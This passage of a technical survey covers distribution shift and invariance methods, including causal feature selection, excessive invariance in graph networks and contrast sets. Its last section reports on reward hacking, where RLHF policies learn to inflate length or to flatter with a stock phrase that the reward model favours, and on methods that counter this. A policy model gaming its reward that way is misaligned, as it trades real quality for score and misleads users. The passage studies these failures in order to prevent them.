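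The most useful environments are those where the proxy points to the wrong label. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)*, Salaudeen and Koyejo added a fourth environment to Colored MNIST, which already had one where the usual link between colour and label is reversed. When the fourth environment kept the usual link, methods still did far worse on the reversed environment than on a typical one. When it reversed the link too, most of that gap disappeared.

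Pretraining is another reason the methods score alike. Researchers usually start from a network already trained on a large collection of images, which may include the supposedly unseen domain. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that pretraining on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, gives networks information about the test domain. The effect is strongest when the test domain resembles ImageNet and does not occur when the two are very different. Holding back the photographs in PACS is therefore a weak test, because every method starts from a network trained on over a million photographs.

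CLIP was known for recognizing objects in drawings and paintings, and many researchers took this as evidence that it generalized to new domains. To estimate how common such images are in web data, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) labelled thousands of images by hand and trained classifiers to separate photographs from artistic images. They found that at least 7.9% of the images in a web collection of 200 million were artistic.

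They then trained one CLIP model on 57 million natural images and another on a set of the same size, with 13 million of the natural images replaced by artistic ones. Both were about 39% accurate on natural test images. On artistic test images, the model trained only on natural images scored 17.8% and the other scored 40.8%. The gap between models trained with and without artistic images stayed about the same as training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more natural images did not close it.

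This kind of pretraining helps both ERM and its competitors, so it doesn't explain why ERM would outperform them, but it leaves less room for an invariance objective to improve performance.

It also makes vision-language models hard to assess. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested such models on the OODSelect subsets without first training them on the datasets. The correlations were now positive, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on the tumour slides. The researchers warn against reading this as robustness. The familiar and selected images may both be new to these models, which weren't trained specifically on either, or both may have been in their training data, since the datasets are public. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* tested such models directly on proxies, and they scored low. Both results are from 2025, so they don't show how the much stronger models of late 2026 would do.

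### Retraining only the last layer

A model can rely on a proxy even though its representation contains the intended feature. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, each +1 or −1. One reports the animal's shape and is right 90% of the time. The other reports the background and is right 95% of the time in training. If their errors are independent, the best final layer adds up

2.2 × shape + 2.9 × background,

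where each weight is the logarithm of the odds that the feature is right. Whenever the two disagree, the background wins. *Last-layer retraining* keeps the encoder fixed and fits a new final layer on balanced data, in which each animal appears equally often on each background. The background is then right half the time, so its weight becomes log 1 = 0, while the weight on shape stays at 2.2. The loss is the ordinary one, and only the data have changed.

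The text study by Grunenwald and colleagues provides indirect evidence that this can work. For both ERM and IRM, they used a frozen language model, DistilBERT, as the encoder and trained only a linear layer on top. On book reviews with a proxy determined by the label, ERM scored 11.7% and IRM 67.2%. The encoder's output therefore contained the information needed to do much better than ERM did, but ERM's linear layer gave too much weight to the proxy. The researchers did not try balanced data, so we can't tell whether it would have matched IRM. The frozen encoder is also a limitation, because an invariance penalty may work less well when training can change the whole network.

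Retraining the last layer needs far fewer examples than training a whole network, but someone must know what the proxy is and label enough examples to balance it. It also can't recover a feature that the encoder has dropped. For example, rebalancing the data would not have helped in the contrastive experiment where the encoder learned the digits but not the photographs. A single accuracy score doesn't distinguish a missing feature from a badly weighted one. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022) therefore propose splitting the error on a new domain by cause. If a new linear layer trained on labelled data from that domain does well, the encoder has kept the necessary features, and an engineer can work on the final layer before trying a new objective for the whole network.

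## Do predictors built on causal features transfer better?

The methods so far had to find the stable features themselves. In a table of survey answers or medical records, the features already have names, so an expert can pick out the causes of the target. If causal features transfer as well as the theory suggests, a model restricted to them should lose less accuracy in a new domain than a model that uses all the features.

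In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this on 16 classification tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. One task is to predict whether a worker earns at least $56,000, with New England as the new domain. Another is to predict whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes, where the domains differ by race.

### Sixteen tasks with hand-picked causes

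The researchers sorted the features using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the target and the target is unlikely to affect it. For diabetes, this left sex, education, marital status and former smoking. A wider set, the arguably causal features, adds those that plausibly but not certainly affect the target and those that the target may affect in turn. Obesity, for example, raises the risk of diabetes, but treating diabetes with insulin can cause weight gain. Some of the remaining features are anti-causal, meaning the target affects them, as diabetes affects blood pressure.

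For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained up to 23 kinds of model and chose the settings that were most accurate on the familiar domains. The table gives approximate accuracy ranges for two of the tasks, across the feature sets and a baseline that always gives the more common answer.

| | Income | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 23 | 25 |
| Arguably causal features | 15 | 17 |
| Causal features | 4 | 4 |
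| Accuracy in the new domain | 60% to 80% | 82.5% to 83.5% |

On all 16 tasks, models using all the features had the best accuracy in both familiar and new domains, within statistical error. Models using only the causal features did worst. This is unsurprising for income, where the causal features are age, sex, race and place of birth, and exclude occupation, education and working hours. The diabetes task is weak evidence either way, because no feature set predicted the diagnosis much better than the baseline.

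Causal models didn't lose less accuracy in the new domain either. Models using all features lost significantly less on seven tasks. Causal models lost less only when predicting deaths in hospital, where the model gave nearly every patient the more common answer. Causal models made similarly uniform predictions on seven of the 16 tasks. A model that ignores its input may lose little accuracy in a new domain, but only because it has learned little that could stop working there.

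Because the researchers may have misclassified some features, they also tested 500 random subsets of the features on each of 14 tasks. A subset clearly beat the full set on only one task, predicting whether a pupil will answer a question correctly. Leaving out the skill that the question tested improved accuracy at new schools, although that skill is almost certainly a cause of the result. The check is weaker for tasks with more features, since 500 is a smaller fraction of the possible subsets (about 8 million for the 23 income features).

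On the eight tasks with enough training domains, invariance objectives (IRM, risk extrapolation and three related methods) never beat standard methods trained on the arguably causal features.

### Were the causes stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the relation between many of the hand-picked causes and the target had changed. They used measurements from Nastl and Hardt's appendix to examine the three tasks on which using all features helped most. In the income task, the relation changed a lot for place of birth and race. In a task about public health insurance, it changed a lot for age and for difficulties with vision and thinking. For many features that were not causes, it changed little or not at all, so restricting a model to the causes kept unstable features and removed stable ones.

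The theory guarantees stability only if the model includes all the direct causes of the target and the mechanism linking them to it is the same everywhere. Survey data rarely include every cause. Mechanisms can also differ between places. Nastl and Hardt cite research in which smaller classes improved teaching in Tennessee but much less in California. Their trial of invariant causal prediction fits this explanation, since the method found no set of features with a stable relation to the target on four of the six tasks where they could run it. But with this much data, its statistical test can reject a set because of a trivial difference.

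Machlanski and colleagues illustrate their point with a simulation. In simplified form, the target is

y = x + s · r + noise,

where x plays the cause, r plays the other features, and s is 1 in training. Suppose x, r and the noise are independent with variance 1. If s is still 1 in the new domain, a model that uses both features has a mean squared error of 1, and a model that uses only x has an error of 2. If s is −1, the errors are 5 and 2. The two models do equally well at s = ½, so r is worth using until its link to the target has lost half its strength. Since r contributes to y in this equation just as x does, the simulation shows the value of stable features rather than of causes as such.

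The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Nastl and Hardt accept the theory but doubt that real tabular datasets satisfy its assumptions, and Machlanski and colleagues' reply gives further evidence that these datasets do not. The reply also criticizes Nastl and Hardt for selecting features without first checking whether they were stable, though that check is possible only on tasks with several training domains.

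### How a feature that is not a cause can help

When a cause is missing from the data, adding a feature that is not a cause can make a predictor more stable. Suppose y = x − 2u, where u is a hidden property of each state, such as its economic policy. In three states, u is 1, 2 and 3, and x averages 1, 2 and 3. Within each state, y rises by 1 when x does. But the state averages of y are −1, −2 and −3, so if x varies less within states than between them, a regression of y on x alone gives x a negative weight. If the data also include a feature that tracks u closely, the regression can recover the correct weight on x, even though that feature has no effect on y.

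Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, simulated a similar case and found that IRM, V-REx and minimizing the worst group's loss went wrong in much the same way as ordinary regression. They then looked for this effect in eight of the data sets that Nastl and Hardt had used. They tracked several quantities as they moved from smaller to larger sets of features, including these two:

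- *Concept shift*, I(Y;E | φ(X)), is the information that the environment gives about the target once the representation is known. It is zero when the representation has the kind of stability that IRM seeks.
- *Conditional informativeness*, I(φ(X);Y | E), is the information that the representation gives about the target within each environment.

Their *sign consistency* metric is the share of cases in which a quantity moved in the helpful direction as accuracy improved. For concept shift, which should decrease, sign consistency was between 0.89 and 0.94 for all five training methods. For conditional informativeness, which should increase, it was 0.89 for gradient-boosted trees, the most accurate method, and between 0.64 and 0.78 for the others. So when extra features improved accuracy, they usually also made the relation between features and target more similar across environments.

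This is weak evidence because the estimates behind it are unreliable. For the original features, the estimated concept shift is close to 2 on seven of the eight data sets, but features can provide at most 1 bit of information about a yes-or-no target. The direction of a change may be more reliable than its size, but it also depends on the estimator.

The accuracies are easier to interpret. The table shows average accuracy on new domains, taken from *When Shifts Happen*, the same team's ICLR 2026 conference slides (Abbavaram, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues).

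| Training method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Minimizing the worst group's loss | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| V-REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

For the trees, using the arguably causal features instead of only the causal ones adds 6.8 points, and including all the other features adds only another 0.3. Three of the five methods do slightly better without those other features. These results are a good reason to keep every plausible cause, but a much weaker reason to keep features that are clearly not causes. The comparison between methods is less informative because the researchers averaged over randomly chosen settings. This probably hurts IRM and V-REx, whose results depend heavily on the penalty weight.

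### How large does the shift have to be?

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give an example in which we can calculate when each set of features is best. The target Y is a measure of skin cancer, X₁ and X₂ are its causes (genetic predisposition and sun exposure), and X₃ and X₄ are symptoms:

- Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise
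- X₃ = Y + noise
- X₄ = Y + noise

X₁, X₂ and each noise term have variance 1. In the new domain, X₁ and X₂ are both higher by t on average, and X₃ is higher by t on average at any given value of Y. X₄ depends on Y as before.

Y has three equally noisy readings: X₁ + X₂, X₃ and X₄. The best predictor from all four features is therefore the average of these readings. Its mean squared error is ⅓ in training. In the new domain, X₃ is too high by t, which makes the average too high by t/3 and adds t²/9 to the error. The table compares this predictor with three others.

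| Shift t | All four features | Both causes and X₄ | Both causes | X₁ only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 1 | 11 |
| 10 | 11.44 | 0.50 | 1 | 102 |

Using only the two causes is never best, because X₄ is stable and adds information. Even the predictor that uses all four features beats the one that uses the two causes until t reaches about 2.4. Using only one cause is always worst, because the model does not account for shifts in the other. Yet invariant causal prediction would report only X₁ if the training environments differed only in X₁. The conservative causal sets in the tabular study may have the same weakness, since requiring near-certainty about each cause tends to exclude real ones.

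Nobody can determine t from the training data, but a few labelled examples from the new domain can help choose between predictors. Kostin and colleagues proved, for linear regression with plenty of training data, that the number of examples needed depends on Δ, the gap between the candidate predictors' errors. With two candidates, if the better one's error is close to the lowest possible, a number of examples proportional to 1/Δ is enough to get its benefit. With too few examples relative to 1/Δ, no algorithm can reliably do so. In the table, the error gap between the predictor that uses all four features and the one that uses both causes and X₄ is 0.06 at t = 1 and 0.83 at t = 3. By this rule, telling them apart takes about 15 times as many examples at t = 1, although a wrong choice there also adds much less error.

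Their procedure also trains a model on the new examples alone and discards any candidate that differs too much from it, so the result is never much worse than ignoring the old data. When one candidate is very good and the others are clearly worse, the number of new examples needed grows roughly with the number of features. Training on the new examples alone would require a number proportional to the number of features divided by the acceptable error, so causal knowledge saves the most examples when the accuracy target is strict.

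### Average error and worst-case error

Which predictor is best also depends on whether we judge by average or worst-case performance. Suppose 95% of new hospitals have t = 0 and 5% have t = 10. The predictor with all four features then has an average error of 0.89, compared with 1 for the predictor with both causes, but its error at the worst hospitals is 11.44. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)*, the proposed causal method was only competitive with others on average accuracy but had the highest accuracy in the worst domain. The tabular study tests each task on a single held-out population, so we can't use it to compare worst-case performance.

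Nastl and Hardt themselves describe a medical case in which causal reasoning should help. In the 1990s, researchers built a model to identify pneumonia patients at low risk of dying, whom doctors could treat at home. Patients with asthma had died less often than others, but only because hospitals sent them to intensive care. A model that learned this pattern would recommend sending asthma patients home, without the treatment that had kept them alive. Testing the model at another hospital with the same policy would not reveal the problem. An engineer has to know why the pattern exists to see that it would no longer hold once doctors followed the model.

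*Partial transportability*, an approach by Jalaldoust and colleagues, calculates how badly a predictor could do in a new domain. The engineer draws a causal diagram and marks which mechanisms may differ between the training domains and the new one. The method then looks for the highest error the predictor could have under any causal model that fits both the diagram and the training data. Suppose the mix of ages may change but the risk of disease at each age stays the same. If a classifier is wrong for 5% of younger patients and 20% of older ones, its error rate at a new hospital cannot exceed 20%.

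Hidden common causes make the calculation harder. With one yes-or-no feature X and a yes-or-no target Y, the hidden causes can only set the value of X and select one of four rules for Y (always yes, always no, the same as X, or the opposite of X). Eight probabilities, one for each combination, therefore fully describe each domain. The method searches for probabilities that fit the training data, match across domains wherever the diagram shows a shared mechanism, and make the error in the new domain as large as possible. For larger problems, neural networks replace these probabilities, and another algorithm searches for the predictor with the lowest worst-case error.

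The bound depends on the diagram. If a mechanism the engineer marked as shared has changed, the true error can exceed the bound. Marking more mechanisms as changeable makes the bound safer, but it may then be too high to be useful.

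## Does invariance training make models ignore changes that matter?

The objectives described so far aim to stop a model from responding to changes that should not matter. A model can satisfy them by also ignoring changes that do matter. Suppose engineers train a language model to give the same answer to an arithmetic problem with or without an irrelevant sentence, such as one about the weather. The model might learn to tell irrelevant sentences from relevant ones, or to ignore every added sentence. Both rules would produce the same scores on the original problems and on problems with irrelevant additions. Engineers could tell which rule the model had learned only by testing it with additions that change the answer, such as "Tom then gives away two apples".

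Researchers call it *excessive invariance* when a model's answer stays the same even though a change to the input has changed the right answer. In the extreme case, the model gives the same output for every input. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) trained MedGemma-4B, a model that answers questions about medical images, to answer rephrased questions consistently. When the loss rewarded only agreement between phrasings, the model learned to answer "Yes" to every question, and its accuracy fell to chance.

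Adding a loss term for correct answers prevented the collapse. The share of rephrasings that reversed an answer fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, while accuracy stayed about the same (84.2% before training and 82.3% after). But an accuracy term only penalizes a model for ignoring information that affects the correct answer in the training data. If every sentence that engineers add during training is irrelevant, a model can ignore added sentences without becoming less accurate on the training data.

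### Robust networks that miss a changed digit

Ordinary training can also produce excessive invariance. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) replaced the visible content of photographs without changing any of a classifier's 1,000 output probabilities. They blame the usual cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using every relevant feature.

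Training for robustness can make models more likely to ignore changes that matter. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied networks trained to withstand small changes an attacker chooses to cause errors. This training requires a network to give the same answer after any change below a fixed size, on the assumption that such a change can't alter the true label. That assumption can fail for handwritten digits, where changing only 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5.

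Choosing a better size limit doesn't solve this. Let ε be the size of the smallest change that turns a particular image into a different digit. Some harmless changes, such as moving the whole digit slightly, alter the pixels by more than ε. A network that is robust only up to ε may fail on these harmless changes, and one that is robust well beyond ε has to ignore the change of digit. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a measure of size without this flaw is as hard as solving the classification task.

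They then altered digits within the usual limits, asked 40 people to label the results, and kept the images that people labeled differently from the originals. On images with a few altered pixels, an ordinary network matched the new labels 80% of the time, while five robust networks matched them 27% to 58% of the time. Another network was proven to be at least 87% accurate when every pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 50 images that a researcher altered by hand within that limit, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it defined the right answer as the original label, even when the digit had changed.

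Standard tests missed this because the data set contains only neat, centred digits, almost none of which resemble the altered ones. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data helped somewhat, but networks trained to ignore large changes still did worse than an ordinary network.

### Three edits to a small graph

With digits, people have to judge whether an edit has changed the answer. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (Dong and Qin, 2026) uses a problem where a proof or an exact algorithm can determine this. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, joined by edges. Each edge has a weight, like the cost of a road between two towns. The *minimum spanning tree* is the set of edges that connects all the vertices with the lowest total weight. If all the weights differ, the tree leaves out an edge exactly when that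 edge is the heaviest on some cycle, or closed loop.

For example, a triangle with vertices A, B and C has edges AB of weight 2, BC of weight 5 and AC of weight 7. AC is the heaviest edge on the only cycle, so the minimum spanning tree consists of AB and BC. A second graph has vertices D and E, joined by an edge of weight 4. The table shows which of the triangle's edges belong to the tree after each of the study's three edits.

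| Edit | AB | BC | AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | in | in | out |
| Attach the second graph by one edge, BD (weight 1) | in | in | out |
| Attach it by two edges, BD (weight 1) and CE (weight 3) | in | out | out |
| Attach nothing, but lower AC from 7 to 3 | in | out | in |

A single connecting edge cannot lie on a cycle, because a loop that left the triangle would have to return by the same edge. The triangle's edges therefore lie on the same cycles as before, and the same ones stay in the tree however large the attached graph is. Two connecting edges create a new cycle, B–D–E–C–B, with weights 1, 4, 3 and 5. BC is the heaviest edge on this cycle, so it leaves the tree. Not every two-edge attachment removes an original edge, so Dong and Qin kept only those that did, and proved that each removes exactly one. In the last edit, lowering AC's weight makes BC the heaviest edge of the triangle,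 so AC joins the tree and BC leaves it.

A network that ignored attached graphs would get the second row right and the third wrong, where it would keep BC in the tree. It could still get the last row right, because that edit doesn't attach a graph.

### What invariance training gained and lost

Dong and Qin trained a graph transformer on a million 16-vertex graphs to predict whether each edge belongs to the tree. Without invariance training, the model was accurate, but additions to a graph often changed its answers. When a 64-vertex graph that it had solved perfectly was joined by one edge to another 64-vertex graph, at least one of its original answers changed in 53% to 66% of cases, depending on the training run. Adding the second graph without connecting it had almost the same effect.

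They then trained new networks on pairs of graphs, with and without a one-edge attachment, using three kinds of objective. Augmentation trains the network on the correct labels for both graphs, and can add a penalty, weighted by λ, when its predictions for the original edges differ between the two graphs. The penalty-only version keeps this penalty but uses labels only for the original graph. The contrastive version treats each original edge's appearances in the two graphs as a positive pair.

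The table gives results for 16-vertex graphs with 16-vertex attachments. A wrongful change is any change in the predictions for the original edges after a one-edge attachment. A response is a changed prediction for an edge whose correct status has changed.

| Training | Wrongful changes | Response to two-edge attachments | Response to weight edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.91% | 97.6% | 99.5% |
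| Augmentation, no penalty | 0.94% | 76.9% | 99.6% |
| Augmentation, λ = 10 | 0.56% | 68.9% | 99.5% |
| Penalty only, λ = 10 | 0.52% | 66.0% | 99.5% |
| Contrastive, λ = 1 | 2.02% | 79.0% | 99.5% |

In all seven versions tested, wrongful changes fell to between 0.52% and 2.02% of pairs, and accuracy on unedited graphs barely changed. But the response to two-edge attachments also fell, to between 66.0% and 79.0%. With the contrastive version at λ = 1, the response fell by almost 19 points, while less than a third of the wrongful changes were prevented. If a wrongful change and a missed response are equally bad, the penalty-only version in the table does more good than harm only when fewer than about 7% of attachments change the answer.

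The weight edits did not show this decline. In training, attached graphs never changed the right answer for an original edge, so a network could lower its training loss by responding less to anything attached. Doing so causes no errors when a weight changes inside the original graph. An evaluator who checked sensitivity using only weight edits would have reported an improvement. With augmentation and λ = 10, the share of perfectly solved graphs on which the network handled both the one-edge attachment and the weight edit correctly rose from 97.0% to 98.9%.

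This explanation fits the results, but Dong and Qin did not identify the mechanism inside the network. Their two answer-changing edits also differ in other ways; for example, the two-edge attachments used unusually light connecting edges. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of edit can reverse the conclusion about invariance training, but not that attaching material is the only difference that matters. On 64-vertex graphs, invariance training also lowered both accuracy and the response to weight edits, so its harm was easier to see.

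### Building the invariance into the computation

The task doesn't force this trade-off. A *block* is a maximal part of a graph that stays connected if any one vertex is deleted. Every cycle lies within a single block, so whether an edge belongs to the tree depends only on its block. Dong and Qin split each graph into blocks and ran the ordinarily trained network on each block separately.

In the small example, attaching D and E by one edge leaves the triangle as its own block, so the network receives the same input and gives the same answer. Attaching them by two edges merges everything into one block, and the network receives all the information it needs to remove BC. On the 16-vertex graphs, this procedure cut wrongful changes from 2.91% to zero. The response stayed about the same, at 98.1% for two-edge attachments and 99.5% for weight edits.

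Running the invariance-trained networks in blocks restored only part of the response they had lost. With augmentation and λ = 10, for example, the response to two-edge attachments rose from 68.9% to 73.4%. A milder change to the ordinarily trained network closed several routes for information between blocks, but wrongful changes remained in 6% to 8% of pairs of 64-vertex graphs. One likely reason is that neighbouring blocks share a vertex, which can still carry information between them.

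Splitting a graph into blocks works because a theorem establishes which parts of the input can affect each answer. Cropping a photograph to the animal is a rough equivalent, but there is no comparable theorem for deciding which sentences of a contract a reader can skip.

The percentages come from small synthetic graphs made by one generator, so they don't predict how much responsiveness a language model would lose. The balance varied even among graph networks. A message-passing network, which sends information only along edges, became less responsive with little gain in invariance. At λ = 1, wrongful changes fell from 8.3% to 7.3%, while the response to two-edge attachments fell from 82.5% to 75.1%. The problem with the usual evaluation generalizes more easily, because one proven case shows that accuracy and invariance scores can both look good while a model becomes less sensitive to changes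 that matter.

### Testing both kinds of edit

Tests can address this by pairing each edit that should not matter with a similar one that should. In the arithmetic problem, a natural match for an added sentence about the weather is an added sentence about giving away apples. Changing a number in the original problem would be a poor match, for the same reason that the weight edits were.

Such pairs reveal failures that one kind of edit would miss. Lee (2025), in *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models*, tested models that score how well a caption fits an image. Rephrasing a caption changed the score by 0.013 on average for the largest SigLIP model and by 0.010 for the largest OpenCLIP model, so the two looked similarly stable. Lee then changed the object, colour or number in the caption so that it no longer fitted the image. OpenCLIP scored the correct caption higher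 than the altered one 91% of the time, while SigLIP did so 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, found a similar gap in GPT-2, a small language model, which they trained to reason in its hidden states instead of in written steps. Each problem describes in words a network of links and asks which of two things can be reached. Late in training, the model was right on 97% of problems after an edit that left the answer alone, but on only 21% after an edit that changed it. Over ten earlier passes through the training data, accuracy on the original problems rose from 73% to 91%, while the share of correct answers that changed when the edit required it fell from 70% to 28%. The model was not trained for invariance, so paired tests are useful for ordinary models too.

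*Contrast sets* are an earlier form of this kind of test. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Basmova and colleagues had experts make small edits to test examples, usually so that the right answer changed. One edit changed "two dogs" to "three dogs" in a description of a picture. A model passes a set only if it gets the original and every edited version right. Across ten language data sets, the models of the time did worse on the edited examples than on the originals. One reading-comprehension model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2, and it passed 39% of its sets. The researchers also tested people on four of the data sets. People did almost as well on the edited examples as on the originals in three of them, and scored 6.8 points lower in the fourth.

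Gardner and colleagues point out that a contrast set can reveal a failure but can't prove that a model is right about every nearby input. A test also needs edits that leave the correct answer unchanged. If every edit reverses the answer on a yes-or-no task, a model could pass by changing its answer whenever the text changes.

### Training on edits that change the answer

Models can also be trained on examples edited to change the correct answer. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to reverse the opinion in film reviews without making unnecessary changes. A small network trained on the original reviews correctly classified 79.3% of unseen original reviews but only 55.7% of revised ones. Training on both kinds raised these figures to 81.7% and 92.0%. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) describes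 a method that trains language models not to react to harmless edits or ignore important ones, and reports that it improves robustness to both kinds of edit.

Dong and Qin suggest adding answer-changing attachments to invariance training but do not test this. A network trained this way might learn to respond only to the kinds of edit it was shown. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) found this in models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Models trained on edits that only inserted words scored 79.3% on new insertions but 67.8% on edits that replaced words. Models trained on the same number of ordinary examples scored 75.2% on those replacements. Joshi and He explain the problem using a linear model. If none of the edits change an intended feature, it stays the same while the label changes, so training treats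 it like a proxy. Using more types of edit, with the same total number of examples, improved accuracy on a different data set.

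## Can reward models be trained to ignore length and flattery?

Many prompts have no single right answer to check a reply against, so developers train language models on people's preferences. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and a *reward model* learns to give the preferred replies higher scores. The language model, called the *policy* at this stage, then learns to write replies that score highly. If the score rises with a proxy such as length, the policy learns to produce more of it.

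### From choices to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(x, y) is the score of reply y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training raises the average log-probability of the choices people actually made.

A reward model can lower its loss by using any difference between two replies that helps predict which one was preferred. For example, *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that the preferred answer was longer in 67.8% of pairs in RLHF-V, a set of comparisons between answers about images. A reward model given only which answer was longer would best fit these choices by adding log(0.678/0.322), or about 0.74 points, to the longer answer's score. The same model trained on another set, POVID, would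 learn to penalize length, because the preferred answer was longer in only 31.5% of pairs.

Length can predict people's choices because thorough replies tend to be longer. But people may also choose a reply because it is long, sounds confident or agrees with them. The proxy can then influence the label itself, unlike in the cow photographs, where the label was correct and the background only appeared alongside it. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind therefore doesn't remove the bias. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that many reward models score close to chance on the hard setting of RM-Bench, a benchmark that controls for style.

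### How a length bonus produces longer replies

Suppose the best reply to some question takes 200 words, and the reward model adds half a point for every 100 words.

| Length | Quality | Length bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 1.75 | 0.50 | 2.25 |
| 200 words | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 300 words | 1.75 | 1.50 | 3.25 |
| 400 words | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely, so a policy that starts at 200 words moves towards 300, and its score rises while the quality of its replies falls. If people judged by quality alone, they would prefer the 200-word reply 56% of the time, but the reward model predicts they would prefer it 44% of the time. Doubling the length bonus would move the highest score to 400 words, where quality is only 1.00.

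Developers usually penalize the trained model for moving away from the original model, as measured by the KL divergence between their output distributions. This penalty limits the drift towards long replies, but it also limits real improvements.

In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observed the same pattern in a simulation. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its choices. When they trained a policy against an ordinary small reward model, the policy's score from that model kept rising while its gold score eventually fell. Researchers call this *reward hacking* or *overoptimization*.

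### Penalizing a named nuisance

If developers can name the proxy and measure it, they can penalize its link to the score. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, call their version *causal reward modeling*. For length, they sort replies into bins and minimize

−log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected) + λ · Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′).

σ(z) is 1/(1 + exp(−z)), so the first term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. P_m is the distribution of scores in bin m, and MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) is a kernel measure of the distance between two distributions. The sum covers all pairs of bins. A conditional version applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected replies. The goal is counterfactual invariance, but independence alone does not guarantee it.

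To test the method on flattery, they added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to the preferred reply in 80% of pairs and to the rejected reply in the other 20%. They then trained policies based on Llama-3 8B against each reward model and sampled 50 replies to every test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 replies contained the phrase on 92.7% of prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced that share to 62.6%, and the conditional penalty reduced it to 19.8%.

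The difference between the two penalties fits the analysis by Veitch and colleagues. In the experiment, the researchers placed the phrase according to the label, so the label caused the proxy, which suits the conditional penalty. When people choose a reply because it is long, the proxy influences the label instead, and the unconditional penalty is the better match.

In the test prompts, the user always suggested the correct answer, so "Yes, you are right" was true. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty can suppress a stock phrase, but not that it stops a policy from agreeing with users' mistakes.

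Wang and colleagues also trained policies to classify reviews after making every positive training review mention one concept, such as food or price. For price in restaurant reviews, the conditional penalty cut a measure of bias from 18.9 to 0.5. But on film reviews that mentioned the concept, average accuracy was 58% with the conditional penalty, 74% with an ordinary reward model and 88% with the unconditional penalty. For length, policies trained with either penalty did better than those trained on an ordinary score with points deducted for length, though the researchers report this result only as curves.

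A penalty on length can also do harm, because length sometimes reflects quality. For example, it would lower the score of a proof that needs two pages. Suppose 70% of long replies and 40% of short ones are good. By the bound from the example of the two hospitals, if a score is independent of length, its error rates for long and short replies sum to at least 30%.

### Pairs that show what should matter

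Instead of naming what the score should ignore, developers can specify what it should reward. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, do this with a method called Crome:

1. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites existing replies to make one of these qualities better or worse. The better version of each pair gets the "preferred" label.
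3. The researchers attach pairs of replies, both original and rewritten, to an unrelated question. Neither reply answers that question, so they label the pair a tie.
4. They keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train on these together with the original data.

For a tied pair with a score difference of Δ, the loss is

−½ · [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

The loss on a tied pair is lowest when Δ, the difference between the two replies' scores, is zero. It is 0.69 there and rises to 1.13 at a difference of 2 points. Tied pairs handle length more flexibly than a direct penalty does, because the reward model can still score a reply higher for adding a missing step, but not for adding words to an off-topic reply.

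On RewardBench, a set of comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning, Crome raised the average accuracy of a reward model based on Gemma-2-9B from 81.2% to 87.8%. RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs, scored 82.5%. Most of Crome's gain came from safety and reasoning. Crome also did better than the other methods on 21 of the 23 kinds of rewording and irrelevant addition in reWordBench, none of which it had trained on, which is evidence that it helps with unnamed proxies.

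Srivastava and colleagues used *best-of-N selection*, in which a fixed model writes N replies and the reward model picks one. They did not train a policy against the score. With 32 replies per prompt, GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick 45% of the time and the ordinary reward model's pick 22% of the time, and the rest were ties.

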